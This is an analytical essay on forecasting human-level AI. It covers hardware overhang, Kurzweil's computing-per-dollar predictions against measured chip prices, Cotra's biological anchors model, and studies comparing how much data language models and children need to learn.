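If Curtis was right that only software was missing, then the longer the software took to develop, the more computing power would be available to run it. Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, worked out the consequences in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010).

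Critics in the 2000s started from an argument that Moravec, Solomonoff and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had all made in some form. It holds that processing power greater than the brain's will be cheap within several decades, and that people will probably develop the software within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, because people can have a powerful computer without knowing how to program it.

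Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, thought the critics had a point. Better hardware had clearly helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often seemed to produce bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. Sandberg suggested that AI depends on rare inventions that must come in sequence, because researchers need the results of one experiment to design the next. Ten thousand people working for one year would therefore probably not make more progress than a thousand working for ten years.

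Shulman and Sandberg then compared two situations. In the first, hardware is the bottleneck. Researchers know how to write a human-level program and are waiting for a computer that can run it. They will run the program as soon as they can barely afford to, so the first copy will take up most of a very large computer. That will leave little capacity for more copies, and their number will grow only as fast as hardware improves.

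Now suppose software is the bottleneck. Hardware becomes powerful enough and keeps getting cheaper for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, they have far more computing power than one program needs, a surplus Sandberg calls a "hardware overhang". They can immediately run many copies of the program, or a larger or faster version of it.

The longer the software takes to arrive, the larger the surplus. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and a project's whole budget would initially run one human-level program. If the software arrives ten years late, the same budget runs 32 copies on the first day. If it arrives twenty years late, the budget runs about 1,000, and at thirty years about 33,000. Had the software been ready from the beginning, the project would also have been running about 1,000 copies by year twenty, even with no help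 from the AI, but people would have had those twenty years to get used to them as the number grew.

What the bottleneck is affects how fast the transition happens as well as when. Sandberg concluded that anyone optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual change, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a change that was both late and smooth. He also considered a late change more dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AI safe, and whoever got there first would have a large advantage and a reason to cut corners. Possible responses are to work on the software obstacles now or to put more effort into simulating brains. He thought hardware might be the limit on brain simulation instead, although that work could also get stuck on neuroscience and build up an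 overhang of its own.

The basic argument is sound, but it assumes that the missing software arrives nearly complete. If weaker but useful programs come first, people will already be using much of the spare hardware to run them, and the change will be less abrupt.

The two halves of the case are also in some tension. If ten thousand human researchers can't do ten years of work in one, ten thousand copies of a human-level program running at human speed presumably can't either. The developers would have to use the surplus to run the program faster. A program that thinks a thousand times faster can work through a long sequence of ideas in a thousandth of the time, but it will still have to wait for the experiments Kelly describes.

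Kelly's argument gives a coherent reason to expect a late, smooth transition. If machines lack experience of the world, spare chips can't supply it. A program that needs ten years of new observations will need them however much hardware is available, unless its copies can gather observations separately and pool them. Sandberg knew of this possibility. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reproduces his list of possible limits, which names the gathering of empirical information separately from software complexity and hardware. The article says it can refute the case against an intelligence explosion based on such limits.

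Kurzweil expected human-level software about a decade after a $1,000 computer could run it, so his dates imply a hardware overhang. At the one-year doubling time he gave in his reply to Lanier, a $1,000 computer could by then run about a thousand such programs. Yet he expected no sudden break at that point. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, recalls asking him why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil answered that they were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky thought this was bizarre, because it treated superhuman minds as a product of the trend and ignored how they might change it.

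### What the critics did not measure

These critics and their opponents gave figures for processor speeds, programmers' output, Koza's inventions and the minutes a customer spent training speech software, but none of them compared how much experience a machine and a person need to learn the same thing. Lanier, Allen and Greaves were not mainly concerned with learning. Kelly, Szabo and Curtis were, but they argued from examples. The comparison would have been hard to make, because the learning programs of the time did narrow jobs and had no education comparable to a person's. Language models later made it possible to quantify the objection, because developers can count the tokens in a model's training data and researchers can estimate how many words a child hears.

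## What happened when computers reached the brain's estimated power?

Around 2020, $1,000 bought far less computing than Kurzweil had forecast, but AI developers could spend much more than that. The largest computers of 2020 exceeded most estimates of the brain's processing power, and by 2023 developers were training models with more arithmetic than a brain probably performs in a lifetime. The models became very capable, but they did not learn the way people do.

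### What $1,000 buys

In his Scientific American article, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to perform 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second by around 2020. Checking this forecast requires choosing a numerical precision, the number of binary digits (bits) the computer uses for each number. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal places. Newer chips often run faster with less precise numbers, and neural networks still work well with them, so AI developers commonly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. "Calculations per second" doesn't specify a precision, so it's unclear which one Kurzweil's forecast calls for.

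In 2020 a V100, an Nvidia chip popular in AI research, cost about $10,000 and performed about 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. So $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s, 1/2,000 of the forecast. Video-game cards provided more computing power per dollar. Steven Ponce, who charted price data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the best card of 2022 at over 50 billion 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar. That is about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000, or 1/400 of the forecast.

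For more recent chips, Epoch AI counts bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. With 16-bit numbers, that is about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000, or 230 times less than Kurzweil's figure. With 8-bit numbers, it is about 115 times less. Both comparisons favor Kurzweil's prediction because they use the chips' theoretical top speed and leave out the cost of the rest of the computer.

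Kurzweil overestimated the growth rate of computing per dollar, which he thought was doubling every year. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.07 years for the graphics chips (GPUs) that machine-learning researchers typically use, and 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the doubling time was 1.7 years, with almost all the improvement coming after mid-2024. Nvidia's GB300, which came into use in 2025, does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the company's P100 from 2016, whereas nine yearly doublings would have produced a 512-fold increase.

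The difference is much larger for the 2045 date, which requires $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, the rate since 2023, $1,000 will buy that much in the mid-2090s. Kurzweil also expected that by the early 2030s, the new computers made in a year would match the combined processing power of all human brains. By his estimate of 10^16 calculations per second per brain, the AI chips that customers bought in the last quarter of 2025 match about half a million brains.

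### How much depends on the brain estimate

Kurzweil might have been right about the date if the brain does less computing than he thought. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, a ten-thousandfold range.

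Carlsmith relied mainly on counting what the brain's parts do. As *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes it, the brain has about 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as roughly one FLOP. Carlsmith gave less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina, because he wasn't sure how much computation it takes to reproduce everything the retina does, or how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. He also derived an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

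He concluded that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is less than 10 percent. He stressed that the science is far from settled. The table below uses Epoch AI's average price for 16-bit computing at the end of 2025 and assumes that the recent growth rate continues.

| Brain's processing power | Cost of enough chips, end of 2025 | When $1,000 is enough |
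|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | $110 | by 2020 |
| 10^14 FLOP/s | $1,100 | 2026 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | $11,000 | 2032 |
| 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s (Kurzweil) | $230,000 | 2040 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | $1.1 million | 2044 |

Kurzweil's forecast was therefore either correct or up to about 24 years early. He wrote that a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. At the measured growth rate, making up that error would take about 17 years.

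For human-level AI, though, the $1,000 threshold hardly matters. At Carlsmith's central figure, enough chips to match the brain cost about as much as a used car. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer already ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above his whole plausible range. If processing power had been the only thing missing, Fugaku could have run a human-level program that year. Carlsmith points out that a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it, but the larger problem was that nobody had such a program.

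Kurzweil had allowed about a decade for the software, and developers produced it by training neural networks. Training a network takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

### A lifetime of computation

A person learns for years, so a model's training run is better compared with all the computation a brain does as the person grows up. Ajeya Cotra calculated this total in another report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where "TAI" stands for transformative AI. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP.

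OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5. The largest figure Epoch AI gives is about 5 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025.

| Model | Lifetimes if the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s | At 10^15 | At 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4 | 2,100 | 21 | 0.2 |
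| GPT-4.5 | 6,400 | 64 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

By the middle estimate of the brain's speed, training GPT-3 took about three years' worth of a brain's computation, while training GPT-4 took 21 lifetimes' worth. Training Grok 4 took more than a lifetime's worth at every speed Carlsmith found plausible. Kurzweil's own numbers imply that a 20-year education takes 6 × 10^24 calculations, and GPT-4's training also exceeded that figure, using more than three times as many.

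This rules out the idea that a network trained by current methods becomes equivalent to an educated adult once it has done as much arithmetic. A person with one lifetime of computation can start an unfamiliar job, improve at it for months and retain what they learn. Grok 4 has used perhaps 500 lifetimes of computation, but its weights are fixed once training ends. The extra arithmetic was still useful, since such a model can answer questions on more subjects than any one person could, but it produced a different mix of abilities.

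The comparison also leaves out what people inherit. Cotra notes that evolution may have given babies some inborn grasp of faces, the structure of language and the behaviour of physical objects, all of which a network has to learn.

AI systems can also be trained on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime while using less computation than a brain does in that time. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equates to about 100 lifetimes of human reading, using only a tenth of a lifetime's computation. It therefore did about a thousandth of the arithmetic a brain does for each second's worth of reading. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience and about 10^23 FLOP. The poor data efficiency of these two systems therefore can't be blamed on their having done more computing than a brain.

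### Biological anchors

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like Kurzweil, she began with the brain's processing power, but she then multiplied it by the amount of training a machine would need:

training FLOP = F × H × N.

F is the computation the model does to process one second of human experience. Cotra set it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for less efficient design. N is the number of data points the model has to learn from. She assumed that a model with ten times as many parameters would need about six times as many data points. H, the "horizon length", is how many seconds of experience make up one data point, or roughly how long it takes to find out whether a change made the model better or worse.

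Horizon length depends on the task. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, but one that learns to run companies might wait years to find out whether a decision was good. Long tasks do not always require long horizons. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary of the report, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of writing an essay. A model may be able to do this well after learning only to add one good sentence at a time.

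Astral Codex Ten simplifies the formula to H × 10^30, which implies about 10^14 data points. Training takes 10^30 FLOP with a horizon of one second, 10^33 with a horizon of 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), and 10^36 with a horizon of a million seconds (about 12 days). Kurzweil's hardware estimate corresponds only to F.

Cotra wasn't sure how much training to assume, so she combined several possible answers, or "anchors". The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary of the report, and the weights are Cotra's.

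| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain does from birth to age 32, plus a large allowance for worse methods | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 15% |
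| Genome | Long horizons, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since neurons first evolved | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. That anchor is an extremely rough calculation. She treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm with a 10,000 FLOP/s nervous system, then multiplied by 10^21 animals and 10^16 seconds.

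Learning efficiency affects Cotra's estimates in two ways. First, it determines how much data a network needs. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5 percent partly because machines need many more examples than people do to learn comparable skills. Second, training may have to produce the ability to learn efficiently. The long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors all assume that a transformative model needs some critical ability that evolution developed, such as learning quickly from few examples. To train a model to learn a new skill over several months, developers might have to give it many separate attempts, each counting as one data point.

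She used this idea to test the genome anchor. She calculated that if the anchor were right, a model that learns a new video game within minutes should have cost only about $2.25 million to train in 2020. Researchers had tried to build such a model without success, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

### What a thousandfold difference does to the date

If machines need a thousand times more data than a forecaster assumed, and the data are available, training a model of the same size takes a thousand times more computation. The length of the delay depends on how fast affordable computation is growing, counting improvements in algorithms.

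Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says Cotra's assumptions amounted to effective compute growing 3.6 times a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in the compute required would cause a delay of about five and a half years. The actual rate was 10.7 times a year, which cuts the delay to about three years. If spending and algorithms stayed fixed while chips improved by 49 percent a year, the delay would be about 17 years. A thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency would bring the date forward by the same amounts.

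These delays are surprisingly short for such a large error, and they explain why forecasts based on computation can seem so robust. In his 2022 post, Alexander changed several of Cotra's assumptions at once, including the weights and how much companies would spend, and her median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The writer known as Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. That is a little unfair, since the model also forecasts spending and algorithms, but like Kurzweil's it relies on exponential growth to limit the effect of mistakes.

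The calculation applies only to data that developers can get by spending more. Cotra estimated when the computation would be affordable, but Karnofsky warns that having a model attempt an important task a huge number of times could be too difficult.

### How Cotra's forecast has fared

Cotra's model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. It is too early to check those dates, but not the assumptions behind them. According to Astral Codex Ten, she came close on spending and on the price of computing. Her main error was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent.

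Cotra had relied mostly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained well-known networks until each one matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, and found that matching it took 44 times less computation by 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a harder and less clearly defined goal. But later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered. She had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

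In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and its result was 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's version, the result was 2030. That is close to Kurzweil's date, but a model whose result moves 13 years when someone updates its inputs is weak support for any particular year.

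Grok 4 gives a rough idea of how far the industry has come on Cotra's scale. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, its 5 × 10^26 FLOP would equal about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the lifetime anchor's median and about a thousandth of the short-horizon anchor's median. Grok 4 didn't transform the economy, so the lifetime anchor, which comes closest to human learning efficiency, looks even less likely than it did in 2020.

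Cotra's method for estimating the efficiency of machines also has a problem. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, notes that she put human designs at roughly 300 times worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the learning algorithms of 2020. Cotra did use real training results to estimate how much data a network needs, but her allowance for the gap between machines and brains was largely a guess about engineering in general.

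### The case for processing power

The best-known argument for computation is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. He argues that building human knowledge of a subject into programs helped at first but later held them back.

Sutton's examples beyond chess include Go, where programs built around human insight lost to programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers wrote programs to look for edges and other features until neural networks learned better features from examples. He concluded that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computation grows.

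Developments since 2019 have supported Kurzweil. Allen and Greaves had expected human-level software to require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, but language models became useful without one. Epoch AI points out that researchers had proposed many of the successful algorithms decades before there was enough computation to make them competitive. Since 2020, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year.

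By 2026, AI was solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a full year.

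These proofs are strong evidence that a learner can need far more data than a person and still outdo the experts in a demanding field. But processing power is unusually useful in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof. A developer with enough chips can therefore let a model make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that work. The proofs are much weaker evidence about work in which feedback is slow or expensive.

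### Compute, data and algorithms grew together

Sutton's argument also doesn't separate processing power from learning efficiency. He compares general methods with hand-built knowledge, and learning is one of his general methods. A network design that learns more from each example fits his lesson, as long as it keeps improving with more computation.

The growth figures have the same problem. The 10.7-fold yearly gain in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective combines 3.6 times more computation with algorithms that use it 3.0 times more efficiently. Measured in doublings, algorithms account for nearly half of the progress. Developers also trained larger models on more text, and often on better text. Better text can look like an improvement in algorithms because it reduces the computation needed for a given result.

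When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI may estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, as it did for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Using those estimates to show that compute predicts test scores would be circular. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3 don't have this problem because they are based on hardware and training time.

Grok 4 shows that scale alone doesn't guarantee the best model. Its developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. Some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements other companies had made. This is only one case, and the companies differ in many other ways.

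Better algorithms also depend partly on computation. Transformer reports that the big AI companies use a lot of computation on experiments to find the best training recipes before a long run. A company with more chips can test more ideas, so some of what looks like progress in algorithms is an indirect result of processing power. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train a 2020 design on 2020 data with a 2026 budget, and a 2026 design with a 2020 budget. Hernandez and Brown's study did part of this for image recognition by holding performance fixed and measuring how much less computation newer designs needed.

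## How much more data do machines need than people, and is the comparison fair?

Leading language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much language as a person encounters while growing up. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years contain roughly 100,000 waking hours, so a new adult has encountered about 200 million words. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens is about 100,000 times the new adult's total, and 200 trillion is about a million times.

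The human figure could be several times too high or too low, but that hardly matters when the ratio is this large. The machine figure is a bigger problem because it is the amount developers used, and a model might need less than that to match a person. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the 2023 report on a contest for training models with little text, put the ratio at only 1,000 to 10,000. The ratio has grown since then because developers have trained models on more text. The models have learned more from it, including dozens of languages and far more facts than anyone could remember. The comparison therefore does not meet Chollet's condition that both learners reach the same level of skill.

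Game-playing programs also need much more experience than people. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, first imitated 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes per game. It then played against versions of itself for 44 days on many computers at once. This self-play adds up to about 13,300 years, based on a calculation from DeepMind's published training details. Some estimates are much higher, up to 10,000 lifetimes. A professional who practised ten hours a day for ten years would accumulate about four years of play, so AlphaStar's total is at least 3,000 times as much. However, twelve training setups shared those 13,300 years, and each one's share is closer to 270 times the professional's total.

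### What children see and hear

Children learn language from more than words. A child who hears "zebra" may be looking at one, while a model trained only on text has to learn what a zebra is from the words that appear near "zebra".

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 how much data a child takes in through the eyes. He assumed that two million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes per second during the 16,000 hours a child is awake in the first four years. The total is about 1.15 million gigabytes, 57 times as much data as a text corpus of 10 trillion tokens. If the same rate continues until age 12, the child will have taken in about 170 times as much data as the corpus contains.

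LeCun's figure of 80 bits per second for each fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured the signals that guinea-pig retinas send in response to natural scenes, and estimated from them that a human retina transmits about 10 million bits per second through a million fibres, or 10 bits per second for each fibre. The second eye also adds little, since both eyes see mostly the same things. And text corpora have grown since LeCun made his estimate.

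| | LeCun's figures | With measured retinal output |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres, after allowing for overlap between the eyes | 2 million | 1.2 million |
| Bits per second per fibre | 80 | 10 |
| Visual input by age 12 | 2.8 × 10^16 bits | 2.4 × 10^15 bits |
| Tokens in the text corpus | 10^13 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Bits per token | 16 (as stored) | 4 (after compression) |
| Visual input compared with text | 170 times | 15 times |

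Even a fifteenfold advantage may overstate the strength of the objection. A child who looks at the same bedroom wall every morning receives millions of bits and learns almost nothing new from them. There is also no agreed way to convert sight into text. At four bits per token, the visual input in the right-hand column would equal 600 trillion tokens. Patel estimates that everything a person senses by adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, thousands of times fewer.

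His reply to the objection avoids this problem. He says that people blind from birth miss nearly all of this input yet are no less intelligent, except at tasks that require sight, and that the same is true of deafblind people. He cites no study for this, but if it is true, general intelligence probably doesn't depend on how much visual data a person takes in. He also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, which is less convincing because signing is language and should be counted.

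Blind people still handle objects, move around and talk with people who respond to them. Their example is good evidence against counting bits, but it doesn't show that a learner could learn without any contact with the physical world.

### What evolution could have passed on

A baby's brain also starts with structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps pretraining corresponds to evolution and only the later stages of training correspond to childhood.

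Patel answers that the genome is too small for this, just as Kurzweil noted that it is too small to list the brain's connections. The genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so each takes two bits and the whole sequence fits into about 750 megabytes. A model with five trillion parameters needs at least five terabytes, several thousand times as much. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain.

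The genome could hold something much shorter, such as rules for changing the connections between neurons, the drives that make some experiences rewarding, and a few strong assumptions about the world. Patel mentions the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who thinks evolution's most important discovery was the brain's loss functions, the measures of error that the brain reduces as it learns.

A short rule can do a lot, and curiosity is an example. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must complete a long series of steps before scoring any points, so a program that acts at random almost never finds a reward to learn from. DeepMind's Agent57 gave itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari collection, including Montezuma's Revenge, although it practised far more than any person would.

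Researchers have also tried to give language models useful assumptions before they see any language. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on piano music, artificial grammars, protein sequences or patterns generated by simple rules, then on English, Dutch and Chinese. With the best of these materials, a model needed about 60 percent as many tokens to predict text as well as a model without the first stage of training, even counting the tokens used in that stage. But it did no better on tests of linguistic ability, and using English Wikipedia for the first stage worked much better than any of the other materials.

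A saving of 40 percent is tiny next to a ratio of 10^5. But evolution may have given people much better assumptions than piano music can teach, and the figure of 200 million words leaves out the immense number of lives this took. The machine's count likewise leaves out the decades of experiments through which researchers found the transformer and good ways to train it.

### What older learners already know

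People also start a new task with knowledge from earlier ones. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps in a simple video game where the player climbs ladders, avoids dangers and collects a key to open a door. Most people know what to do at once, because they recognize the ladders and the spikes look dangerous.

The researchers then removed these cues in different versions of the game. Some versions replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks or added blocks that did nothing. Others covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made objects with the same function look different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled in an unfamiliar direction. Masking the main visual cues together raised people's average finishing time from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to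 memorising which moves worked.

A reinforcement-learning program that played a smaller version of the game was largely unaffected when the researchers hid what the objects were, because it had started with no information about them. But it did slow down when things with the same function no longer looked alike.

Prior knowledge therefore made people more than ten times faster at this game. The full effect is probably larger, because even in the hardest version players knew that objects persist, that their key presses moved something on the screen, and that games have goals. AlphaStar had to discover all of that. Much of the difference between it and a professional must come from what the professional knew before the first match.

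Adults bring prior knowledge to a new task, which weakens any comparison with an untrained network. But people get that knowledge from experience too, and all of that experience fits into one childhood. Prior knowledge would explain the whole gap only if a machine with a childhood's worth of varied experience could then learn as quickly as an adult. No existing algorithm can take in 18 years of ordinary life and then learn to drive from a few dozen hours of lessons. Supporters of current methods can reply that nobody has trained a large enough network in this way, since a brain has many more connections than today's models have parameters.

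### Models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM Challenge makes the comparison fairer by limiting the training data. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, about what a child encounters by age 13. Another category has a smaller limit of 10 million words.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from several years. The best model scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million, while individual people score about 90. According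 to studies the review cites, children process grammar much as adults do by age five, when they have heard about 50 million words.

On this test, the difference between people and machines is surprisingly small. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some small models judged these sentences about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens, more than 10,000 times as much text. Estimates of how much data a machine needs to learn basic grammar will therefore be far too high if they are based on the training data of large models.

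Machines do much worse on less common constructions. To turn "the boy who is sleeping is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A rule based only on word order would move the first "is" and produce "is the boy who sleeping is happy?" Children learn to avoid this mistake even though they hear few sentences that would rule it out. The small models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed barely did better than chance at forming questions, and raising the training text from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help.

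The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from such cases that children must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider. Some researchers think language models have refuted him by learning grammar without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues reply that models trained on a realistic amount of text still fail at the disputed constructions, though this doesn't prove Chomsky right.

The results are also poor on tests of meaning and everyday knowledge. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a report from a team that competes in the challenge, gives scores for leading models in the 10-million-word category as of September 2026. On questions about everyday physical actions, the models scored between 36 and 41 percent, while guessing would score 37.5 percent. In another test, a model reads about objects being moved between boxes and has to say what a box now contains.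 The highest score on that test was 29 percent.

Those models had read only as much as a very young child hears, so it would be unfair to expect them to have an adult's common sense. But Charpentier and colleagues describe a more direct comparison, in which Askari and colleagues tested how well models and children recognise when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

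Too little training data can also limit a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, known as in-context learning. The organisers considered testing the models with prompts alone, instead of training them further for each task, but concluded that the models had too little training data to develop this ability robustly. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times the challenge's upper limit. Children can copy a pattern from one or two examples long before they have heard that much language.

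The contest gives machines some advantages over a child. Models may go over their text up to ten times, and before 2025 there was no limit. More repetition improved scores in the 2024 round, which also produced the 81 and 86 percent results on grammar. The leading 10-million-word entries of 2026 get only 67 to 73 percent on the grammar test, though the public leaderboard ranks them by nine measures. The organisers defend repetition by saying that people can remember and learn from what they have heard, but few people remember 100 million words exactly.

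Competitors can also choose their own text, and many don't choose the kind children hear. Speech addressed to children made up about a tenth of the training data for the winning model in 2024. The choice of text seems to matter little. In one experiment, a model trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children did no better or worse on the grammar test than one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Teams have also tried giving models simple sentences first and harder ones later, as parents tend to do, without consistent gains.

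In a review by Wilcox (2025), the challenge's organisers conclude that a model can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. This conclusion fits the results on common grammar but is too generous for question formation or conversation.

### Models that see what a child sees

If text models struggle because they can't see, training a model on sights and speech together should help. Developmental psychologists have made this possible by fitting young children with head cameras. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video from one child and transcripts of what people said. It learned to connect some words with the right objects, and could recognise examples of those objects that it hadn't seen before. A follow-up got similar results with three children and several network designs, according to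 *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026).

A more demanding test was much less encouraging. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of head-camera video and tested whether they could match nouns, adjectives and whole sentences with pictures. The models scored 50.5 and 53.6 percent, where guessing would score 50. The same designs scored 62 and 67 percent when trained on a similar amount of data from captioned photographs.

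A caption describes its photograph, but a parent may talk about lunch while the child looks at a shoe. Lin and colleagues tested how much this mismatch matters by giving photographs random captions. When three quarters of the captions were random, the better model's score fell only from 66.5 to 61.2 percent. When all of them were random, it fell to 48.8 percent. By their measure, the speech in the children's videos was almost as unrelated to the picture as random captions are.

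Children evidently find the connection anyway. They can follow a parent's gaze, see where someone is pointing, and pick up the shoe to find out what happens. They also have much more time, since 863 hours is only about three months of waking life, and no child knows many words by then. The poor scores show that current methods can't learn much language from this amount of video, but not how the same methods would do with several years of it.

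Three months of visual experience may be enough for a machine to learn vision without language. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of children's video. The network sees one full frame and 10% of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, so the network can use the visible pieces of the later frame to work out how those things moved.

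The researchers could then extract information from the trained network by altering its input. To find the edges of a cup, for example, they could shift one small patch of the cup and see which other parts of the predicted picture moved with it. Using this method, the network identified the farther of two points with over 90 percent accuracy. It also tracked movement and separated objects about as well as several systems trained on human-labelled examples, and predicted what happens when a hand pushes or lifts something. A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it processed the recordings only once and in chronological order.

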